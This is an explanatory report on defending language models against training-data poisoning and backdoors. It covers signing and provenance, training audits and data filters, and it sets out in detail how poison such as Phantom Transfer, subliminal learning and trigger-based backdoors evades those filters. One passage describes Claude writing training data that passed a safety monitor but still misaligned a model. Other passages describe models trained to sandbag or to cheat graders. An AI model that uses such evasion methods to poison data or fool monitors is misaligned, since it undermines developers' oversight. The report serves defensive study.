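Developers can adopt these measures gradually. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2025), whose participants include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sets out three maturity levels for model signing. At Level 1, a developer signs the model as a single object so that later tampering can be detected. At Level 2, signatures also link the model to the data sets and earlier models it depends on. At Level 3, the signed records use a structured format that software can read, so an organisation can enforce rules automatically, for example by rejecting any model without a record of its training data.

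The main government guidance on data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that the original data set carry a signature, that anyone who revises it sign the revision, and that organisations record changes in a signed, append-only ledger. It also advises developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the whole database.

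In their guidance, the agencies also ask suppliers of data sets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certificate covers only poison that the supplier has already found. The agencies describe filtering web-scale data as a best-effort endeavour and say they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for it. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now.

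The agencies also suggest adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, provided the poisoned ones are few. This advice looks weaker in light of later pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which extra clean text did not protect the larger models.

### How widely developers sign data sets and models

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models or data sets for 2026, but indirect evidence suggests that signing is patchy. Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, has long let developers sign uploads with GPG, an older signing tool. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few developers did so, probably because managing keys takes a lot of work and signing slows uploads.

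Sigstore removes most of the work of managing keys, but its maintainers still labelled its tool for signing models as alpha software in *model-signing 1.1.1* (October 2025), the newest release as of May 2026. CoSAI reports that leading technology companies are already implementing model signing, but gives no figures. Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the provenance of training and fine-tuning as frequently incomplete or impossible to verify, and designed their gate to work when it is missing.

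Signing seems to be less advanced for data sets than for models. The OpenSSF format can include data set files, but both OpenSSF and Sigstore described signing data sets as a future extension when they promoted model signing. A developer in 2026 could therefore sign its own data, but requiring signatures from its suppliers would often have meant giving up much of the available data.

### Two incidents in May 2026

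Two attacks in May 2026 give some evidence of how much these checks help. Both spread software that steals passwords and other credentials. Neither involved poisoned training data, but the same checks apply, and an attacker with a developer's credentials may be able to alter data sets or publish models in the developer's name.

On May 11, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages belonging to TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), this took six minutes. The attack became part of a wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, that SLSA says spread to more than 170 packages. The attacker had got malicious code into TanStack's release process, and that code published the packages using the project's identity. The packages therefore carried genuine attestations that named the correct source and build system.

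The SLSA project disputes several reports that these attestations met SLSA Build Level 3, because the provenance built into npm, the registry that distributed the packages, reaches only Level 2. A system with Level 3 isolation would have blocked the route the attacker took. An isolated rebuild from source would also have differed from the published packages. The packages would have passed checks on their signatures and on whether they came from the expected build system.

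Both runs that published the malicious packages failed, and according to SLSA, simply alerting on packages published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert, and an outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes later. The runs failed only because the malicious code happened to break TanStack's tests, which the project regards as luck, since a quieter attack could have continued for hours.

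Provenance would have done better against another part of the same campaign. The attacker uploaded a malicious version, 2.4.6, of the Python package that programs use to reach models from the French AI company Mistral. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), a security advisory, notes that Mistral's public code repository contained no matching version, code change or release run. The upload had bypassed Mistral's usual process, so a user who required provenance from that process would have rejected the package. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to a developer's compromised device and said the malicious version was available for about three hours.

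The other incident involved impersonation. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a repository that copied the description of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, almost word for word. Its instructions had users run a script that installed credential-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns.

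A signature check would have caught this repository if OpenAI had signed the real release and users had required OpenAI's identity. A check that accepted any valid signature would not have helped, because the attacker could have signed the fake files under another identity. Without an OpenAI signature to compare, the gate that Tan and colleagues propose might have helped, because it inspects scripts that come with a model and quarantines files whose origin it cannot confirm. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

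### Checking that a model was trained on the declared data

A signed record of training data is only the developer's statement, so an employee could train on poisoned examples and record clean ones. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect this, called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor, such as a team supervisor, checks a trainer's work during training. Earlier methods recomputed long stretches of training afterwards, which takes too much computation for large models.

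In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The same starting weights, batch and settings should give almost the same new weights every time. The trainer therefore gives the auditor the weights before and after a step, along with the batch and settings that supposedly produced the change. The auditor repeats the step, but updates only the last layers of the model, and accepts the trainer's result if

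‖*W*(auditor) − *W*(trainer)‖ < *ε*

The *W* terms are the two versions of the updated last layers, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the sum of squared differences). The auditor sets the threshold *ε* from the variation between honest runs. If the trainer secretly used a different batch, the distance should exceed *ε*.

Updating only the last layers saves work because the program calculates adjustments backwards from the model's output and can stop early. The shortcut is accurate for one step, but over several steps the trainer's early layers change while the auditor's stay frozen. In experiments, detection became worse when checking up to four steps at once.

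The method was tested by fine-tuning four small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on a few hundred examples. One backdoor made a model refuse harmless requests. It succeeded 16% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, when 10% of a batch was poisoned, and 69% to 88% of the time when 25% was. Checking only the final layer revealed a clear difference at 10% poison in most of the models, but only at 50% in Llama-3.2-1B. Checking a few more layers improved detection on that model. The method also exposed trainers who ran up to three extra poisoned steps without reporting them.

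Seddik and colleagues report these results as distances between weights and give no detection or false positive rates, so it is hard to say how often the method would wrongly flag an honest trainer.

Verification was up to three times faster than training, and the researchers estimated that checking every step would take about 30% as much computation as training. The auditor can also check a random sample of steps. If she checks 10% of them, which would add about 3% to the computation, and always recognises a false batch, she would have an 88% chance of catching a trainer who cheats in 20 steps (1 − 0.9²⁰).

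The trainer has to disclose the exact batch in its original order, the model's architecture and weights, the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), the loss function that measures errors, the random seeds, and the software and hardware configuration. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one copy of the weights is about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A company could share all of this with an internal auditor, but few would share it with a customer or regulator. The auditor also needs hardware identical to the trainer's. The method works poorly with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves most of the original weights unchanged.

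Seddik and colleagues have not tested larger models or pretraining. Their lowest poisoning rate, 10% of a batch, is also far above the rates in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, where most batches would have contained none of the 250 poisoned documents. Misreporting one document in a large batch would change the weights much less than misreporting 10% of it. If the poison is already in the declared data, an honest trainer will pass every check, so the developer still has to examine the data.

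## Filtering suspicious examples before training

A data-level filter scores each training example and removes those whose scores cross a threshold. Filters measure different properties, and each works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the property it measures. Researchers report the detection rate, which many papers call recall, and the precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. They often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which reaches 100% only if the filter flags every poisoned example and nothing else.

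### Comparing word frequencies

A model learns to respond to a trigger only if the trigger appears in enough training examples, and word-frequency filters look for this repetition. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive reviews, 5% of the positive ones, without changing the labels, so a person reading any one review would have found its label correct. The model then labelled 99% of negative reviews ending with the phrase as positive, compared with 10% for a model fine-tuned on clean reviews.

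The defence counts how often each word appears under each label. A neutral phrase that appears in 5% of positive reviews and almost no negative ones stands out. In the reported experiments, this comparison detected the attacks and identified the trigger words.

An assistant's answers have no labels, so the defender has to compare the data with something else. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) divide each word's count in the suspect data set by its count in a reference set of ordinary instructions and answers. They choose a threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate on another public data set. This filter stopped standard poisoning attacks in their tests, but not poison spread across a whole data set. It also needs a clean reference on similar subjects, because comparing medical questions with general chat would produce many unusual words even without poison.

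Clean data also contains repeated phrases, which cause false alarms. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a filter for images paired with text, combines phrase frequency with other measures, such as whether similar images have similar captions. It ranks the examples by several measures and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some adaptive attacks, and it removed examples from data sets that contained no poison.

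### Scoring text with a language model

A simple filter uses a language model to measure each example's perplexity, or how improbable its text is, and removes the most improbable examples. This works if the poison contains odd strings. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test on poisoned fine-tuning data in which the poison was more predictable than the clean text. At a false positive rate of 5%, where flagging examples at random would have caught 5% of the poison, the perplexity filter caught only 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task, and none of those with a trigger based on meaning.

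A second filter in the same test removed the examples on which a partly trained model made the largest errors. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The filter's AUROC was between 0 and 0.03 on three tasks, so it ranked nearly all the poison as less suspicious than the clean data. The researchers suggest that removing examples with low suspicion scores might work better, but a defender would have to know in advance which end of the ranking contained the poison.

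A language model can also judge which examples are suspicious. In the version that Draganov and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini reads 1,000 examples and lists suspicious themes, then goes through the data set and removes examples that match them. Such a model can recognise harmful content that contains no unusual words, but only if the harm is visible in the text it reads.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on poison made up of ordinary-looking questions and answers on the right subjects. The filters were a judge that rated each example on matters such as safety, privacy and relevance, and three programs that look for unusual text. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples. The best, which looked for unusual text in the answers alone, missed more than half and had an F1 of 0.378.

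### Clustering internal representations

A poisoned example may look like normal text but affect a model differently from a clean one. Some filters therefore examine activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind for classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels.

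The defender first trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example. For each label separately, the defender then compresses the activations to about ten dimensions and splits the examples into two clusters. The classifier recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its appearance but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the trigger, so the activations for the two images should fall in different clusters.

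The splitting step always produces two clusters, even in clean data, so the defender has to check whether either is poison. The most reliable test was to retrain without a cluster and have the new model classify the examples in it. If the model mostly gave them a different label from the one they had in the training data, the cluster was poison. Comparing the sizes of the clusters took less computation. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, so a more uneven split suggested poison.

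In the experiment on text, the researchers added a made-up signature to positive film reviews, labelled them negative and mixed them into the training set. The method separated the poisoned reviews perfectly, putting 479 reviews in the smaller cluster and 4,798 in the larger. It was also nearly perfect on images of handwritten digits, where clustering the raw images had an F1 of only 15.8%.

The tests of activation clustering used small classifiers, and the poison made up at least 10% of the class it targeted. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. The method is also harder to apply to language models, because free-form answers have no labels for sorting the examples before clustering.

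### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published the other main early method. It also starts with a classifier trained on the suspect data. For each label, the program takes every example's representation, the list of numbers *R*(*x*) from one of the later layers, and subtracts the average representation *R̄* for that label. It then finds *v*, the direction in which these centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector. The outlier score of example *i* is the square of its projection on that direction:

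*τ*ᵢ = ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

If a small group of poisoned examples lies far from the rest, it pulls *v* towards itself, so its members get high scores. The defender chooses an upper limit *ε* on the share of poison, removes a fraction 1.5*ε* of the examples from each label, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch. The method therefore discards data even from labels that contain no poison.

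The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In 16 set-ups, one round of filtering removed every poisoned image in nine and left at most 57 in the others. Models trained on the unfiltered data misclassified 74% to 99.9% of images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within a percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

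The paper also proves that the method is guaranteed to separate poison from clean data when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The required distance therefore grows as the poisoned fraction *ε* shrinks. At 5% poison, a distance of about 11*σ* is enough. At one poisoned document in a million, as in the largest pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the guarantee requires about 2,450*σ*. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

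Later researchers had to adapt the score to other kinds of data. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports that one direction was not always enough to expose poisoned code, so its score is the length of the projection onto the ten strongest directions together. Draganov and colleagues avoid training a model on the suspect data. They use an existing embedding model to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, then apply clustering and spectral filters to those lists.

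### GradSentry: scoring each example separately

Clustering and spectral filters compare examples with one another, so they can fail if there is too little poison to form a group or if poison outnumbers clean data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for fine-tuning data that scores each example independently. The filter uses the example's gradient, a table of numbers showing how a small change in each model weight would change the model's error on that example.

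Before fine-tuning, the program runs the example through the model and calculates the gradient for the output layer only. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token, so a backdoor that changes the output should affect the layer's gradient. The gradient is a table of numbers, and the program keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time. It then uses singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into separate directions and gives the strength of each as a singular value. The program keeps the 16 largest, *σ*₁ to *σ*₁₆, which held almost all of the gradient's energy in the researchers' measurements.

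The program divides each singular value by the sum of all 16 to get its share *p*, then calculates the spectral entropy:

*p*ⱼ = *σ*ⱼ / (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₁₆)

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₁₆ log *p*₁₆) / log 16

The result ranges from 0, for a gradient concentrated in one direction, to 1, for a gradient spread evenly over all 16. A gradient spread evenly over four directions scores 0.5. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones on all seven models tested. The researchers' explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

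To set the threshold, the program draws a smooth curve of the score distribution, which should have one peak for clean examples and another, at higher scores, for poison. It places the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks and removes every example that scores above it. If the curve has no two clear peaks, the program uses a threshold of 0.7. The ideal threshold ranged from about 0.70 to above 0.80 across models and data sets, so this fallback is too low for some of them and will remove clean examples in those cases.

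The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-and-answer data sets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples, of which 10% were poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style. Every poisoned answer included an invitation to click a malicious link. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry caught every poisoned example and reduced the rate to 0% in all 16 combinations of data set and trigger.

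The precision figures below are calculated from the published F1 scores. The last two columns show how much data the filters kept from datasets with no poisoned examples. GraCeFul, the strongest earlier filter in the comparison, clusters the gradients of all the examples.

| Data set | GradSentry's detection rate | GradSentry's precision | Clean-only data kept by GradSentry | Clean-only data kept by GraCeFul |
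|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.6–99.8% | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 99.9% | 77.6% |
| NQ | 100% | 95–95.4% | 99.4% | 91.7% |

On WebQA, the filter's F1 score was between 69.7% and 73.4%. Since it detected all 340 poisoned examples, its precision was F1 / (2 − F1), or 54% to 58%. It therefore also discarded roughly 250 to 300 clean examples, or 8% to 10% of the clean data. Discarding them did little harm here, as the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the undefended model's.

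On the poisoned version of WebQA, GraCeFul flagged no clean examples but missed 10% to 11% of the poisoned ones. The attack success rate still fell to zero, so the defence did not need to catch every poisoned example in that test. When WebQA contained no poison, however, GraCeFul discarded almost half of the examples. Defenders rarely know whether their data contains poison, so this false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate.

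Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the scoring method, the threshold rule and the layer it examines. These attackers changed the poisoned examples so that their gradients looked more like those of clean data, but kept the same trigger and malicious link. GradSentry again caught every poisoned example in all eight tests, and the attack success rate, which had ranged from 66% to 99.95%, fell to zero. The researchers did not test attackers who search directly for poisoned examples with low scores, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

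The researchers say the added link dominates the gradient of a poisoned example, so the results may not carry over to poison whose answers look ordinary, like the examples the language model judge missed. The tests also covered only fine-tuning, with at least 1% poison. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, scoring 260 million documents would take one processor 60 to 150 days, and probably longer because web pages are longer than the questions tested. A large developer has enough computing power for that, but nobody has shown that the gradients of poisoned web pages stand out in the same way.

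### Forecasting the effect of a whole data set

Some harmful training data contains no trigger. Fine-tuning on examples with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice in a single field, can make a model misbehave more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers usually discover it by testing the finished model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict it from the data instead.

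The forecaster takes a model, a fine-tuning data set and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It estimates the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that misbehaviour. To measure the actual changes in behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 data sets and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 types of misbehaviour.

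The forecast combines four numbers:

- how often this type of misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes towards it, as rated by a language model that has read samples of the data
- the highest such rating for any type of misbehaviour, which shows how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning

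The forecaster combines the four numbers with a simple logistic regression. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 on stronger models and data sets it had not seen, while leading language models asked for a forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Without the two numbers that depend on reading the data, the forecaster's AUROC fell to 0.736, so much of its accuracy came from general rates of misbehaviour.

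To clean a data set, a program forecasts the risk that training on it will cause each type of misbehaviour, and picks out the types whose risk is above the baseline for harmless data. A language model then uses the forecast and the reasoning behind it to remove the examples that show those types. The program repeats this until no risk is above the baseline.

The researchers first tested whether the forecast helps the language model find bad examples in a mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 of sycophantic business advice and 250 of deliberately poor work on coding tasks (sandbagging). The forecast raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.75, but the detection rate for sandbagging rose from 2% to only 21%.

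They then tested whether cleaning improves the fine-tuned model. When they mixed 100 examples of sycophantic advice into 900 ordinary conversations, cleaning reduced the misalignment added by fine-tuning by 26% on one model and 59% on another. On 1,000 ordinary conversations with nothing added, it removed 24% of the data, and the gains were small and uneven:

| Model | Rise in misaligned answers, no filtering | After forecast-based filtering | After deleting as many examples at random |
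|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |

On GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than using the forecast. An automated auditor also held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, and another model rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The method therefore looks more useful as an early warning about a fine-tuning set than as a way to clean one. It would probably miss backdoors, because the questions used to build it do not contain an attacker's trigger.

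### A 99% filter on web-scale data

A filter that works well on a fine-tuning set can give very different results on pretraining data, where poison is much rarer. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the results for a fine-tuning set like those in the GradSentry tests and for the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues, again taken as 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned.

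| | Fine-tuning set | Pretraining set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples or documents | 5,000 | 260 million |
| Poisoned | 500 | 250 |
| Poisoned and flagged | 495 | about 248 |
| Clean but flagged | 45 | about 2.6 million |
| Flags that are right | 92% | about 1 in 10,500 |
| Poison left in the data | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. Only the share of poisoned examples differs, and that changes the fraction of flags that are correct. For half of the flags on the pretraining set to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

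The developer could not even tell from the number of flags whether an attack had taken place. The filter would flag about 2.6 million documents in a clean data set and about 245 more in the poisoned one, but if its errors were random, the total would typically vary by about 1,600 by chance.

The developer can still discard everything the filter flags. Losing 1% of the clean data would be tolerable if the loss were spread evenly, but filters tend to make their mistakes on particular kinds of text, as the web-data filters did when they blocked genuine technical documentation. Even if almost all its flags are wrong, a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents can force an attacker to plant a hundred times as many. An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive would have to plant 25,000. For planted comments, whose chance of reaching a training set Graf and colleagues put at 0.13%, that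 means trying about 19 million pages instead of 190,000.

This calculation assumes that every poisoned document has the same 1% chance of getting through, but real filters miss some kinds of poison more often than others. If a filter always caught 99 kinds and always missed the hundredth, its detection rate would be 99% on a test with equal numbers of each. An attacker who used the hundredth kind would need 250 documents, the same number as with no filter. The perplexity filter that caught none of the meaning-based triggers failed in this way. A second filter helps only if it catches poison that the first one misses.

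In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make a similar calculation for a much larger model, which they assume has 5 trillion parameters and 20 tokens of training text for each, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They count the 250 poisoned documents as 287,000 tokens. To get that many past a filter, an attacker would have to plant 29 million tokens if the filter caught 99% of them, and 287 million if it caught 99.9%. The larger amount is still only 0.00029% of the training data, so they conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model.

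Banerjee and Aarne's 29 million tokens amount to the same 25,000 documents, at 1,150 tokens each, and their 287 million tokens to about 250,000. The tiny percentage makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker has to write and place all of these documents. Their calculation also assumes that the 250-document result holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiments. Like the example above, it treats the filter's misses as random, which favours the defender. It leaves out false positives, though Banerjee and Aarne note that real filters would also remove enough good data to weaken the model.

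One recommendation is that developers keep their filters secret and regularly plant known poison to check that the filters still catch it. This check can show that someone has tampered with a filter or that it has stopped working, but it doesn't test for kinds of poison that the developer hasn't thought to plant.

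## Poison that no single example reveals

Some poisoning attacks spread a slight bias across thousands of examples, each of which would look normal in a clean data set, so a filter that checks examples one at a time cannot find the poison.

Suppose clean answers use a certain phrasing 50% of the time and poisoned answers use it 51% of the time. A filter that removed every answer with that phrasing would catch 51% of the poison and 50% of the clean data, which is hardly better than deleting at random. In a set of 50,000 poisoned examples, however, the phrasing would appear about 25,500 times instead of 25,000, and chance typically shifts that count by only about 110. A defender who knew which phrasing to count, and how common it normally is, would notice the difference. But if the defender had to check 100,000 such features, about one of them would deviate that much even in clean data. Even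 after finding the right phrasing, the defender couldn't tell which examples to delete.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking individual examples is a fundamentally limited defence for services that let customers fine-tune a model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

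Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way. In another experiment, a misaligned model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment, then fine-tuned a second model on what was left. About 8% of the second model's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for control models. Some of its misaligned answers endorsed murder or the elimination of humanity.

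The researchers also put the numbers generated by the owl-preferring model in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and the model showed no new preference. This is discouraging for filters that use a language model to read the data, because the numbers affected a model trained on them but not one that only read them.

Subliminal learning worked only when the teacher and student models had the same or closely matched base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the student shares the teacher's starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait and will almost always move it closer. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by knowing which model wrote their training data, which requires provenance records rather than filters.

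### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer, the attack in the study by Draganov and colleagues, hides a favourable attitude towards a chosen subject in ordinary-looking questions and answers. It does not need a shared base model, and models from other families pick up the attitude when developers fine-tune them on the data. The data appears to be for teaching short answers. A typical example pairs a question about the capital of Spain with the answer "Madrid."

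The researchers used four subjects (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They defined the attack success rate as how often a model named the subject when asked, in 50 different wordings, for its favourite religion, country and so on. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never named it.

They then tried 11 data-level defences, one of which was a baseline that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The others were two word-frequency filters, two language model judges, a paraphraser that rewrote every answer, four methods that look for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and a classifier trained on samples of the poison. One filter and one judge were basic versions, for a defender who knows nothing about the attack. The other filter and judge were oracle versions with information no real defender would have.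 The oracle judge was told the subject, the mechanism and which model had written the data.

To check that the filters worked at all, the researchers ran them on other people's attacks:

| Poisoned data | Word-frequency filter: detection rate | Language model judge: detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word (basic filters) | 100% | 100% |
| Facts about Hitler that give a model his persona (oracle filters) | 100% | 100% |
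| A set about Israeli dishes (oracle filters) | 0% | 100% |
| Two sets with answers hidden in a code (oracle judge) | not tested | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects (basic filters) | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four subjects (oracle filters) | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Every filter caught less than 6% of the Phantom Transfer data. On a clean set of short answers, the basic word-frequency filter wrongly flagged 3.6% and the basic judge 7.8%, so the judge flagged the poisoned data less often than the clean data.

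In the coded sets, the wording of a harmless-looking reply stood for the answer to a hidden question. A judge that had the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples in each set and kept all 1,035 clean ones. But nobody can write a codebook for Phantom Transfer, because the researchers do not know which features of the text carry the attitude, so the oracle judge could only look for hints of the subject. From the pro-UK set it removed a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful", presumably because it sounded British.

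Removing such examples did little. The table gives the attack success rate after three of the defences:

| Fine-tuned model and subject | 10% deleted at random | Oracle judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
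| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The average rate is 58% after random deletion, 51% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing, at least on GPT-4.1 mini. Paraphrasing is still an unreliable defence, since it left the rate above 40% in half of the cases. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so a ten-point difference may be chance.

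The outlier methods did no better, leaving attack success rates between 30% and 82% on GPT-4.1 mini. Every example came from the attacker, so there was no small poisoned group for them to detect. The classifier had seen real samples of the poison for all four subjects, but it picked the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It eliminated the pro-Stalin effect but left success rates for the other three subjects at 34% to 56%.

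These results come from an unusually favourable setting for the attacker. The main data sets were 100% poisoned, which could happen if a developer accepts a whole data set from an outsider, but not if an attacker adds a few examples to someone else's data. The method has only been shown with short answers, and the planted behaviour was a preference, which is very different from sabotage. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. The strength of the effect also varied between subjects, and they could not predict how.

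The gap in screening extends beyond preferences. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which Claude wrote training data that passed a safety monitor similar to the company's production monitors but still made a small research model misaligned.

### When clean data weakens poison and when it strengthens it

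The effect of Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of poisoned examples in the training data. In a test on Google's Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, 250 poisoned documents were enough however much clean text they were mixed with.

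The trigger probably explains much of the difference. Phantom Transfer in its plain form changes a model's attitude in every conversation, so each clean example counteracts it. Training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. If this explanation is right, adding trusted data can weaken a general bias but not a backdoor.

Adding clean data makes some backdoors more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one came from a user called Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean lists that the original model had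 written for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. A shortage of poison was not the main obstacle either, since training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German at a rate of at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none or all of them were poisoned and peaked at 59% when 30% were.

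The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, always under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the training examples were instead ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed close to the untrained model's. The researchers found the same pattern in a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

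Their explanation is that poisoned data by itself is ambiguous. If every example has both the number task and the name Michael, the model can link the trait to either, and training tends to favour the task because it is the larger feature. A user who chats about something else then sees no effect. Clean examples of the same task show that the task doesn't go with the trait, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in ordinary chat with the trigger is

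*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*K* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *M*))

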